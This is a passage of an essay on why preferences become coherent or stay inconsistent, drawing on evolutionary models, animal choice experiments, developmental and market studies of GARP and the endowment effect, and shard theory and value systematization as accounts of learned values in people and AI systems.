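The new price also causes losses. If the agent now values every hour at $15, it will refuse to pay $25 to leave work an hour early, a trade that its workplace standard rated as a gain of $5. Five such refusals in a year lose it $25 by that standard, more than the annual loss the new price was meant to prevent.

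Keeping both prices and adopting Thornley's rule can cost the agent less. After selling an hour for $9, the agent refuses to buy one back for $29. It forgoes a gain of $1 by its workplace price but avoids an overall loss of $20. The rule becomes less worthwhile as the buying price falls. At $12, the agent gives up a gain of $18 by its workplace price to avoid an overall loss of $3, and Gustafsson's complaint about sunk costs is somewhat persuasive.

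The calculation is different for agents that trade constantly across domains from a common pool of money. A purchasing system that handles 10,000 trades a day and completes a losing round once in every thousand trades would lose $200 a day, which is more than the ten hours of thought would cost.

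## How natural selection produces consistent and inconsistent choice

A bird that wastes food or time by choosing badly tends to leave fewer offspring, so its way of choosing becomes rarer. Natural selection can therefore remove harmful inconsistencies even from animals that could never notice them. But selection favours whatever way of choosing leaves the most offspring, and that need not involve a scale of value. An animal could instead inherit a fixed response to each choice it is likely to meet.

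### Why inherit a scale of value

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares how much an animal needs to choose between pairs of options using fixed responses or a utility function. For N options, fixed responses require a rule for each of the N(N−1)/2 pairs, while a utility function requires only N values and a way to compare them. With ten options, the animal needs 45 rules or 10 values. The values can replace the rules because fitness, the expected number of offspring, is itself transitive.

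The saving is much larger when options are combinations of features. Suppose each option combines one of ten foods, one of ten distances and one of ten levels of danger. That makes 1,000 options and 499,500 pairs. If the effects of food, distance and danger add up, 30 numbers are enough to determine the choice in every pair, including combinations that none of the animal's ancestors met. This works only if all three features count on the same scale.

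Inherited responses also cannot track local conditions that change faster than selection can act, such as which hillside has the most berries this week, but an animal can learn these by looking. Which mix of foods will produce the most offspring is harder for it to learn, but over many generations selection has favored ancestors whose diets produced more. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) models an animal that chooses what to look for and where. In the model, the animals that do best inherit the value of each diet and learn the local chances of finding each food.

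Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers an animal that chooses repeatedly between two sources of food with unknown yields. He proves that if the animal's utility for each amount of food matches the rate at which that amount produces offspring, a simple rule of thumb leads to the evolutionary optimum, whatever the yields turn out to be. The animal needs no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for every possible distribution of yields must produce the same choices as this utility function. But a lineage that has only met a few kinds of food source could do equally well with a cruder rule. In an experiment, great tits choosing between two sources with unknown chances of success gave up some food early on to learn which was better, and came within 5% of the highest possible payoff.

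Animals value food, warmth and sex directly, not just for the offspring they bring. Robson's explanation is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal that tries each once, keeps the one that did better and tosses a coin if they tie will settle on B a third of the time. It averages about 1.56 offspring afterwards, while an animal born preferring A averages 1.67. Animals instead inherit the rates at which they value things, which reflect how much each contributed to their ancestors' reproduction. If conditions change, these rates can be wrong, and the animal is unlikely to find out.

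### Risks that a whole population shares

The same reasoning yields expected utility theory when each animal's luck is independent of the others' and the population is large. A lineage then grows at a rate set by its members' average number of offspring. For a gamble that gives food xᵢ with probability pᵢ, that average is Σ pᵢ ψ(xᵢ), where ψ(x) is the number of offspring an animal can expect from food x. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern formula with ψ as the utility function, so selection favours animals whose choices meet the theory's four conditions.

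Natural selection can favour preferences that violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory when the whole population shares the same luck. Robson discusses a species whose winters are snowy or clear with equal probability. In the extreme case, animals that turn white die in every clear winter and animals that stay dark die in every snowy one, so a lineage whose members all make the same choice dies out in the first winter that doesn't suit it. If each animal instead turns white with probability one half, about half of the lineage survives every winter. White and dark are equally good, so independence requires a coin toss between them to be no better than either, but only the lineage that uses the coin toss lasts. Selection in this setting favours preferences that depend on what happens to other animals as well as on an animal's own odds. These preferences fit expected utility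 theory only if the description of an outcome includes everyone else's fate.

### A scale that is finest where choices are frequent

So far the animal has perceived every value exactly. Robson also considers one that can tell only whether an item of food is above or below some threshold. It meets two items at a time, with values drawn independently from the same distribution, and picks at random when both fall on the same side. If F is the chance that an item falls below the threshold, the chance of picking the worse item is

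½F² + ½(1 − F)².

This is smallest when F is ½, so the best threshold is the median item. With that threshold, the animal errs a quarter of the time. With N thresholds, the best arrangement puts an equal share of items in each interval, and the error rate falls to 1/(2(N + 1)). Nine thresholds at the deciles give an error rate of 5%.

The animal's utility for an item is in effect the number of thresholds the item passes. Utility therefore rises steeply where most items fall and hardly at all where items are rare. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) also takes into account how much fitness each mistake loses, so the best utility function in its model is steepest where choices are frequent and mistakes do the most damage.

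An animal with coarse perception can still choose coherently. As long as its thresholds stay fixed, it has a complete and transitive ranking with many ties, and it chooses at random only between tied items. But the best thresholds depend on which items the animal usually encounters, so they should move when conditions change. Robson and Robalino describe a simple rule that adjusts them this way, in which the interval between two thresholds shrinks whenever an item falls inside it. There is evidence that animals' scales shift. Rats that moved from a small reward to a large one ran faster than rats that had received the large reward all along. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, a region at the front of the brain, respond to the better of two rewards, so the same reward excites them beside a worse one but not beside a better one.

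A shifting scale makes comparisons between domains less reliable. Suppose an animal has one scale for food and another for nest sites, and each adapts to what the animal has recently encountered. After a month of poor food, a mediocre meal ranks high among meals, and the animal may give up a better nest site for it than it would have a month earlier. Some change in that direction is sensible, since a mediocre meal matters more when food is scarce. But the food scale adapts only to reduce mistakes in choosing between foods, so the exchange rate between food and nest sites would change by the right amount only by luck.

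### When the best choice depends on what else is available

Selection can also favour choices that look cyclic even when the animal perceives everything perfectly. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that a second option can influence a choice because it provides insurance against a run of bad luck. Imagine a bird that has two chances to forage before dark and needs one meal to survive the night. It knows of two patches, and both will still be there for the second attempt. The patches could be any two of these three:

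| Patch | Finds food | Stays hungry | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 5% | 15% |

If the bird is still hungry after the first attempt, it should go to whichever patch offers the best chance of a meal. The best first choice then follows:

- Between A and B, starting with A gives a survival chance of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%. Starting with B gives 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 70%, so the bird should start with B.
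- Between A and C, starting with A gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86%, and starting with C gives 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 84%, so it should start with A.
- Between B and C, starting with B gives 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 82% and starting with C again gives 84%, so it should start with C.

The bird picks B over A, A over C and C over B, and it is equally hungry each time. It can risk trying patch A first, which is safe but has little food, when it can fall back on C, but not when its only fallback is B.

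This argument depends on the bird's hunger changing between the two attempts. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, obtained cycles without any such change, for an animal that simply maximizes its rate of food gain. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the two premises: the options present now indicate which options are likely to be present soon, and at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle. Their model uses probabilities that options will appear and disappear. Fixed times make the logic easier to follow. Suppose a shorebird sees two of these three animals at once, and can gain 1 unit of food a minute by foraging elsewhere:

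| Prey | Food | Time to eat | Escapes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 10 units | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Worm | 5 units | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Crab | 20 units | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

The bird should choose the shrimp over the worm, because the worm will still be there afterwards. Eating both yields 15 units in six minutes, while starting with the worm loses the shrimp and yields 9, counting four minutes of foraging elsewhere. If the choice is between the worm and the crab, the bird should eat the worm first and then the crab, for 25 units in eight minutes instead of 22. If the choice is between the crab and the shrimp, it has time for only one, and the crab is better. The bird therefore chooses shrimp over worm, worm over crab and crab over shrimp.

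Both birds have coherent preferences among whole plans. The first always picks the plan with the higher chance of survival, and the second picks the plan that yields more food. The cycle appears only if you record the first item taken and ignore what comes next. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* makes this point about the 2014 result, arguing that the available options carry information, so preferences that change with them can still maximize utility. Broome's reply to apparent cycles is convincing here because the setting changes how much the bird eats, so it belongs in the option's description. A money pump would work on the shorebird only if someone broke the pattern the bird relies on, for instance by removing the worm as soon as the bird started on the shrimp.

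Showing that selection could favour a strange rule does not establish that it did. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) raises this objection to a related model by McNamara and colleagues, of animals whose valuation of an option depends on their condition. It finds that simpler strategies also do well in that model, and concludes that the explanation is incomplete until someone finds a setting where the state-dependent strategy does better.

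### Hunger as a hidden cause

A change in the chooser's state, like a change in the options, can make consistent preferences look inconsistent. Someone might prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These choices don't contradict each other, because her state changed between them. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), who give this example in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that many reports of irrational choice in animals had this cause. Experimenters can tell people what the options are, but they have to train animals by letting them sample the food, and differences in training can leave some animals better fed than others.

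They tested this on European starlings with decoys, inferior options that should not affect a choice between two better ones. One of the better options gave more food after a longer delay, and the other gave less food after a shorter delay. Both gave 0.5 units of food per second of delay. The decoys gave food at half that rate, one with a large amount and a long delay, the other with a small amount and a short delay. But the birds also waited a minute between trials, so those trained with the large decoy ate more overall.

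The first experiment used no decoys. Instead, the experimenters gave the birds extra food to imitate each decoy's effect on intake, and the birds preferred the larger, slower reward more strongly when they had eaten less (p < 0.008). Six other birds trained with the decoys themselves showed the same tendency (p = 0.06). For another six, supplementary feeding removed the difference in intake, and the decoy effect disappeared (p = 0.68). The contrast between those last two results is weak evidence, because with only six birds in each group a small effect could easily have been missed. The first experiment is more convincing because it produced the shift with hunger alone. Changes within sessions also fit an effect of hunger. When the decoys affected intake, preference for the larger reward grew faster over a session in the poorly fed treatment (p = 0.006), but it did not when feeding equalized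 intake.

Hunger can also make an animal's choices more consistent without changing how it ranks foods. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets every pair of five foods. Each monkey's favourites stayed roughly the same, but the share of choice triples that formed a cycle fell from about 15% when the monkeys had eaten recently to 5% when they were hungry. Netzer's model would predict this drop if choosing precisely takes effort and mistakes matter more to a hungry animal, though Yamada also suggests that well-fed monkeys may have been re-exploring foods they already knew.

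### A useful rule in the wrong place

Some animals make choices that lose them food. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings two options, each with a ten-second wait before any food arrived. One gave food half the time, with no signal of the outcome. The other gave food only 20% of the time, but a signal showed immediately whether food was coming. The birds could not use this information, yet they chose the informative option 99.9% of the time and so got 60% less food than they could have. They still preferred it when its chance of giving food fell to 10%, which lost them 80%, and avoided it only when it never gave food.

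The starlings understood the signals. When they could choose between the signals directly, they preferred the one that meant certain food to the uninformative ones more than 80% of the time, and hardly ever chose the one that meant no food. So they favoured the higher chance of food when choosing between signals, but the lower chance at the stage before. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by noting that a predator in the wild abandons the chase and hunts elsewhere once it is sure that its prey will escape, so it loses almost no time. A rule that ignores time spent waiting after failure is certain works well for such a predator, but in the apparatus the bird had to wait the full ten seconds anyway. When the signal came just before the outcome, the starlings no longer preferred the informative option.

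All these choices concerned food, which starlings choose many times a day. An animal's choices can be incoherent even in a domain that constantly mattered to its ancestors, if the experimenter removes an option that was always available before, such as walking away.

### Ranking mates

Mate choice affects the number of offspring more directly than most choices do. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave male fruit flies a choice between females from two of ten inbred strains, testing all 45 pairings. Because the females in a strain are genetically identical, the experimenters could repeat the same choice with many males. Of the possible sets of three strains, 95% were transitive, compared with the 75% expected from random choice. A repeat of the experiment also gave 95%, and males from an unrelated population gave 99%. Males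 still ranked the strains consistently when they were blind or in the dark, or when a mutation impaired their sense of the females' chemical cues.

The evidence for a link with offspring number is weaker. Males tended to mate with the strains that produced more offspring, but the correlation was significant only after Arbuthnott and colleagues removed one highly fertile but unpopular strain. The females' willingness to mate also affected the results. When the researchers corrected for this statistically, 88% of the sets were still transitive, but the relationship with offspring number disappeared.

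Each male chose only once, so the ranking describes the population, and pooled choices are a poor guide to how consistent each male is. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive and consistent with a self-referent directional preference* reports a test of individual fish. Of 40 females that chose among three males presented two at a time, 36 made transitive choices, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

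### The same worm with two foods and three odours

Two studies of the nematode *C. elegans* show that whether an animal seems coherent can depend heavily on the domain. In Katzen and colleagues' study, the worms' choices between two kinds of bacteria met the GARP standard. Selection would favor consistency in such choices because the worm lives in rotting plants among thousands of species of bacteria. Some make it grow quickly, some make it grow slowly, and some kill it.

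Katzen and colleagues held each worm in a tiny channel, varied the relative abundance of the two bacteria, which served as their prices, and recorded electrically how much of each the worm swallowed. The worms chose consistently whether or not they had fed on the two bacteria before. Worms seem to inherit mostly a way of acquiring values, because newly hatched larvae show no preference between most harmless bacteria and come to favour the more nutritious kind over about a day of eating. The test was easier to pass than one with more foods. With two foods, a chain of choices can contradict itself only if some pair of those choices contradict each other directly, so the experiment could not have revealed a cycle among three foods.

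*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) tested whether worms' preferences among smells and tastes form cycles. The researchers placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with a different attractant on either side, and counted where the worms went. They compared all 378 pairs of 28 options, which were various doses of seven chemicals and a blank. In more than 85% of pairs, the worms preferred whichever option was more attractive on its own. Of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that could be classified with confidence, only 3% were fully cyclic.

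Iwanir and colleagues then adjusted the doses and found a cycle that appeared reliably. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The few worms that chose trimethylthiazole over diacetyl the first time preferred diacetyl when they chose again, so disagreement between worms did not cause the cycle. It arose from how the odours interact. A low background level of diacetyl weakened the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole, and a moderate level turned it into repulsion. A background of trimethylthiazole left the attraction to diacetyl unchanged. Recordings from individual neurons showed a similar asymmetry in the cells that detect the two odours, so the inconsistency probably arises in the worm's senses, before the worm makes anything like a comparison of values.

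The two results are compatible. Eating gives the worm feedback about how good a food is, but the attraction to these odours is inborn, and in the experiment the odours did not lead to food. Worms searching a rotting fruit meet mixtures of odours, and may seldom have had to choose between any two of these three chemicals at these doses. If so, the cycle did their ancestors very little harm, and selection had little chance to remove it.

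*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* observes that natural selection does not follow principles of coherence. Selection can also produce a steady exchange rate between goods in different domains, where animals often had to give up one for the other and misjudging the rate greatly reduced their fitness. Food and safety are the most likely case, because a foraging animal may have to weigh them many times a day. Selection was unlikely to produce a consistent exchange rate, or any rate, between goods that an animal's ancestors seldom had to choose between.

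## How learning within a lifetime makes preferences consistent

An animal can revise the values it inherits and learn values for things its ancestors never saw. Learning makes an agent's values consistent when the agent encounters two things in sequence and uses its value for one to correct its value for the other. If it never corrects two values against each other, they can stay inconsistent however much it practises.

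### Checking a table one piece at a time

John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) explains the mechanism with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The program stores its results in a table, or cache, so that it can look them up instead of recomputing them. If someone tampers with the table so that three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, those entries alone reveal an error, because 3 + 5 is not 11. If the first two entries are right and every check of this kind passes, the whole table is right.

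A table that fails only one check can still contain many wrong entries. If the program continues from the 11, it will store 16, 27 and 43. These pass the check because each is the sum of the two entries before it, but every entry from the 11 onwards is wrong.

Stored values allow the same kind of check. In Wentworth's second example, a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a fourth rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd n into 3n + 1. Doubling has no effect on other numbers, and neither does a move that would leave the range. Only the final number earns points. Let Vₜ(n) be the most points the player can still end up with when holding n after t turns. From 23, the four moves lead to 25, 22, 23 and 70, so a correct table must satisfy

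V₅(23) = max{V₆(25), V₆(22), V₆(23), V₆(70)}.

This kind of condition, which ties the value of each situation to the values of the situations that can follow it, is called a Bellman equation. If every entry satisfies its equation and the last entries match the points on offer, the player can get the best possible score by always moving to the number with the highest stored value, without planning the whole game.

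In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the table usually starts out wrong and the learner repairs it along the way. A simple form of the repair is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)],

where s is the situation the learner has just left, s′ is the one it has reached, r is any reward it collected on the way, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how badly the entry for s fails its check. Q-learning, a widely used method, stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it in much the same way.

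Suppose a learner walks from a street to a bakery and gets bread worth 8. All values start at 0, and α is ½. The first trip raises the bakery's value to 4 but leaves the street's at 0, because the bakery's value was still 0 when the learner arrived. The second trip raises the street's value to 2 and the bakery's to 6, and the third raises them to 4 and 7. Both approach 8 with more trips. A café on another street, where the learner never goes, keeps its starting value.

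Wentworth thinks people learn values in roughly this way, but can also assign a value to something without experiencing it, as when someone tells them broccoli is healthy. This spreads values faster, but it also spreads errors. For example, a person who hears often enough that spreading some message is important may come to value spreading it, whether or not it serves anything else they want.

The checks can reveal incoherence only in an agent that cares solely about final outcomes. If the agent also cares about what happens along the way, any table of values is consistent with some set of immediate rewards. One commenter gave the example of a man who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act honourably at every moment. Wentworth's examples also leave out chance and tables that are only approximately coherent, though he expects the argument to extend to them.

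### Two tables that pass every check

The sequence 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11 passes every Fibonacci check, just as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 does, because the checks relate later entries to earlier ones and don't determine the starting values. In the number game, the last turn sets the values, because the points enter only then. The equations for all the earlier turns are the same whatever the points are. Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, these equations don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale.

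An agent with one table for shopping and another for work can therefore pass every check within each table and still go wrong when it compares entries across the two. The agent that values an hour at $8 in the store and $30 at work has this problem. More practice in either setting will make it better at acting on the value it uses there, but won't reconcile the two values.

The prices could come together if the agent's choices in one domain led into the other. Suppose the agent pays for an hour off work on Friday and spends it driving to a cheaper store, a use of time it values at $8. Its workplace value of $30 is then $22 too high. With a step size of ½, the first such Friday lowers that value to $19 and the second to $13.50. If the agent instead used free hours on Saturday to catch up on work, its shopping price would rise towards $30. Either habit would lead to a single price, but the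 price would depend on the habit.

### Choosing snacks at seven, eleven and twenty-one

People's choices become more consistent as they grow up, at least in simple tests. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) showed children and students 11 lists of bundles of potato chip bags and fruit juice boxes. The participants circled their favorite bundle on each list and received one of their choices at the end. The researchers then counted how many of each person's 11 choices were involved in a violation of GARP.

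| Group | Number | Average violations | No violations | Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choice | – | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Nearly all the improvement came between ages 7 and 11. Even the youngest children chose far more consistently than chance, and their violations were small by the Afriat index. Older children differ from younger ones in many ways besides their experience with snacks, so the result doesn't show that learning caused the improvement. Mathematical ability was one possible explanation, but the sixth graders' scores on a state mathematics test had no significant relationship with their violations.

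The revisions participants made fit the idea that young children were still working out what they liked. Everyone had two chances to revise their choices. Second graders changed two choices on average, compared with 0.75 for undergraduates, and they were the only group in which making more changes was associated with significantly fewer violations.

Harbaugh and his colleagues had first tried economics graduate students and faculty as their adult standard. Most of them had learned to be consistent without learning anything about their tastes. They chose bundles at the extremes because they knew this would guarantee a perfect score, and they said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred.

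In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) used the same 11 lists to test whether experience in one market makes people more consistent in another. They recruited 6- to 18-year-olds at a shopping mall hosting a sports-card show. Those who had come for the cards averaged fewer than two violations when choosing between bundles of chips and juice, while those who were just visiting the mall averaged about 4.5. Trading cards may have taught the first group to choose consistently, or people who already choose consistently may be more drawn to trading cards.

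To separate these explanations, List and Millimet gave some of the mall visitors, selected by the hour they arrived, about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to trade or keep. Seven months later they repeated the test with gum and candy bars. Among the mall visitors who came back, those who had received cards and traded them averaged 2.85 violations, while those who had received none and stayed out of the market averaged 3.78. This gap could easily arise by chance (p = 0.32). List and Millimet conclude from a fuller analysis with statistical controls that market experience makes choices more consistent. But only 104 of the 277 people they tried to contact took part again, and some of those given cards became regular traders by their own choice. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence that consistency carries over from cards to candy.

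### What traders learn, and what they avoid learning

Sports-card shows also provided the best-known evidence that experience can remove an inconsistency in adults. The inconsistency is called the endowment effect, and Jack Knetsch demonstrated it in 1989 by giving some people a coffee mug and others a candy bar, then offering each person a swap. Few people in either group accepted. Since the experimenter decided who got which item, about half of the people should have received the one they liked less and wanted to trade, whatever their tastes. A fixed ranking of mugs and candy bars therefore can't explain why both groups kept what they had. People with a preference gap between the two items would produce the same pattern if they kept what they had unless the alternative was clearly better.

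John List repeated the experiment with card dealers and visitors in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), using two pieces of sports memorabilia of similar value. About 45% of dealers traded, close to the expected half, but only about 23% of visitors did. Visitors who normally made six or more trades a month behaved like dealers. In a follow-up, people took part in four weekly sessions, and their reluctance to trade declined but did not disappear.

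The habit seems to carry over to other goods. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, again used mugs and chocolate bars, with more than 375 participants from the card market. Inexperienced people again tended to keep what they had, but those who traded cards eleven or more times a month showed this tendency much less. They had mainly become more willing to give things up, not more eager to acquire them. Most adults buy things every day but hardly ever sell anything, so ordinary shopping would give them little practice at giving up goods.

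Surprisingly, years of trading cards can help someone decide between a mug and a chocolate bar. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, doubt that the traders had learned what they liked. They distinguish uncertainty about which item is better from uncertainty about trading itself, such as a fear of being cheated or of offending the other person. Someone who is nervous about trading will turn down the trades that would show there was nothing to worry about, so people may learn this very slowly in an open market.

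They tested the idea on 74 students in Martinique. In three practice rounds, each student received one of two goods, such as coffee or rice, and could trade with the others. In half of the sessions, students who still held their original type of good at the end of a round had to hand it back. Everyone then received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper as thanks, and could privately swap it for the other. Students who had been free to trade as they liked still tended to keep the item they were given, but those whom the rule had pushed into trading did not. Three rounds of unwelcome trades had the same effect as a great deal of voluntary trading in List's studies. In terms of the value tables, the rule led students to try choices they would otherwise have avoided.

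Other evidence suggests that trading changes people and doesn't only attract unusual ones. PsyPost (2016) reports a University of Chicago study in which two months of paid trading on eBay reduced the response to selling in a brain area often associated with pain.

The effect of experience is far from universal, though. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely describes a student project by Sean Tamm, who tested 30 car salespeople and 46 realtors. Those who received a mug wanted about three times as much to sell it as the others would pay for one. A student project is weak evidence, but a much larger study found a similar effect. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2018), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, followed Indian investors who had entered lotteries for newly issued shares. Months later, even among very active traders, winners were far more likely than losers to own the shares, although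 the losers could have bought them on the market.

Laboratory procedure matters as well. People are often reluctant to trade away something they have just been given, and the usual explanation is that they value it more because giving it up would feel like a loss. Plott and Zeiler (2005) dispute this in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*. They argue that the way experimenters hand out the goods may be responsible, since a participant may take a mug for a gift and think it rude to give it back. When they changed the procedure, the reluctance disappeared. If they are right, some of what looks like learning to have consistent preferences is learning how to behave in an exchange.

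### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

The two coherent tables closely resemble how people set prices. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"*, Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, and some of the purchases went ahead on those terms. Students with above-median digits offered 57% to 107% more than the rest, depending on the product. Those with digits in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly all the students priced the keyboard above a trackball, and the better of two wines above the other.

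People's prices for similar products were sensible relative to one another, but the overall level of those prices depended on chance. In further experiments, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. They asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but they asked for more at every duration if the first price they had considered was higher. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec call this coherent arbitrariness. A researcher who saw only how one person's prices rose with duration would conclude that the person had a stable dislike of the noise and knew how strong it was.

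Later studies found that the starting number had a less reliable effect. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only weak effects on what people would pay or accept for common goods and lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated a noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate average effect across dozens of studies. Irrelevant numbers do seem to affect the prices people give, but usually less than they did for the keyboard.

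Preferences can also become more consistent during a single decision. For *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak had people rate features of jobs, such as the salary, the commute and the office, before they knew that they would have to choose between two offers. As people considered the offers, but before they committed to one, they came to rate the features of the job they were starting to favour more highly and those of the other job less highly. Putting one job in a more attractive location was enough to improve people's opinion of its other, unrelated features.

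By the end, each person's values agreed with their choice, but making the choice had helped to produce those values. In a 2008 follow-up, *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, the same group found that the shifts had largely faded when they measured the ratings again later. This kind of coherence lasts for one decision. If a different feature tips the next decision, the same commute may matter much more or much less to the same person.

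### Whether experience uncovers preferences or makes them

Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. On his view, people have consistent preferences all along, but at first they act on impulse or misunderstand the task. Practice, feedback and real stakes help them find out what they want. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic hold that people often have no existing preference to discover, and construct one when they need it from cues in the situation.

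Both views predict that people become more consistent with experience, so the children's scores and the card traders' behavior don't show which view is right. If people are uncovering fixed preferences, starting prices should matter less as they learn. But if they are constructing preferences, people who began with different starting prices could settle on different values, and each person's values could still be fully consistent.

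Two experiments tested this with repeated markets. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had small groups bid for the job of listening to the noise. Bids within each group converged, but groups that started with a high price stayed above those that started with a low one. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found signs that people's bids drift towards recent market prices. Markets of this kind bring people's bids together, but that doesn't show that any of them has learned what the good is worth to them.

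The evidence better supports the view that people construct their preferences for unfamiliar things, such as the price of half a minute of noise, and discover their preferences for things they have tried many times. A seven-year-old can check a choice of potato chips against experience of how they taste, but nobody gets comparable feedback on how many dollars a noise is worth. Comparisons between distant domains are more like pricing the noise, because people make them rarely and seldom learn whether they were right. So even if people discover their preferences in most everyday choices, that gives little reason to expect them to trade off one domain against another at a stable rate.

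### Values that depend on context

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes how whole values, not just prices, could form in this piecemeal way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes the theory as treating a value as a "shard", an influence on decisions that earlier rewards created and certain contexts activate. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a friendship shard that affects their choices in situations like those where it formed. The theory draws on neuroscience, and an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) presents it as a way to think about what AI systems will come to value, based on similarities in how they and humans learn.

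If this is right, we should expect learning to produce local coherence. Reward shapes each shard within its own kind of situation, and nothing fixes how much one shard counts against another until both are active in the same decision. A person may be a reliable friend and a reliable employee for years before a friend's wedding falls on the day of a work deadline. What they choose then, and how it turns out, begins to determine how they trade off the two values. Some writers also infer that learned agents will never settle on a single fixed goal, but others dispute this.

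*Shard Theory*, a 2024 essay by ErisApprentice, compares shard theory with psychological and neuroscientific research on learning. It finds that the theory fits well with conditioning, in which a response becomes tied to the setting where reward followed it, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which could make learned values less tied to particular settings. For example, someone who decides on reflection that they have been neglecting their friends can change what they do at work, at home and on holiday at once, without being rewarded separately in each place.

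### Absorbing narrow values into broader ones

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a learning process that could make values much less local. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as special cases of a simpler, broader value, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. For example, many separate worries about people damaging nature may turn into a general commitment to protecting the environment. Utilitarians go furthest, replacing many moral intuitions with concern for total welfare.

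Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and preserving the agent's existing values, which he calls conservatism. Both have counterparts in neural networks, since training tends to favour simple solutions that generalize, and each step changes the network only slightly. If training led a model to replace several narrow values with a broad one, training in one domain could change its conduct in another.

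An agent that repairs its table of values only from experience learns how to trade off friendship against work by facing a conflict between them. Systematization can give the agent an answer before any conflict arises, because it comes to value both as forms of welfare. But the broader value settles comparisons by adding something that the old values did not contain. It fills the gaps in the simplest way, whether or not the agent would have endorsed the result case by case. It can also overturn preferences the agent already had. In Ngo's example, someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever that is useful. He thinks discussions of shards tend to overlook this possibility, in which a bargain among shards leaves some of them with almost no power.

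Values can also become narrower. An AI system that has learned to value acquiring resources might go through further training in which money is the only resource. Valuing only money would then earn as much reward as valuing resources in general, and if it is the simpler value, it may replace the broader one. The system would become more consistent because it would no longer value other resources.

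One commenter objected that an agent has no reason to systematize its values. If it values X, Y and Z, and W is a simple rule that generates all three, it still cares about X, Y and Z. It might use W as a shortcut for quick calculations, but it would keep checking W against X, Y and Z. Someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute does not stop wanting this after learning what the machine is for. On this view, people drift from their original values to the shortcut because human memory and attention are imperfect.

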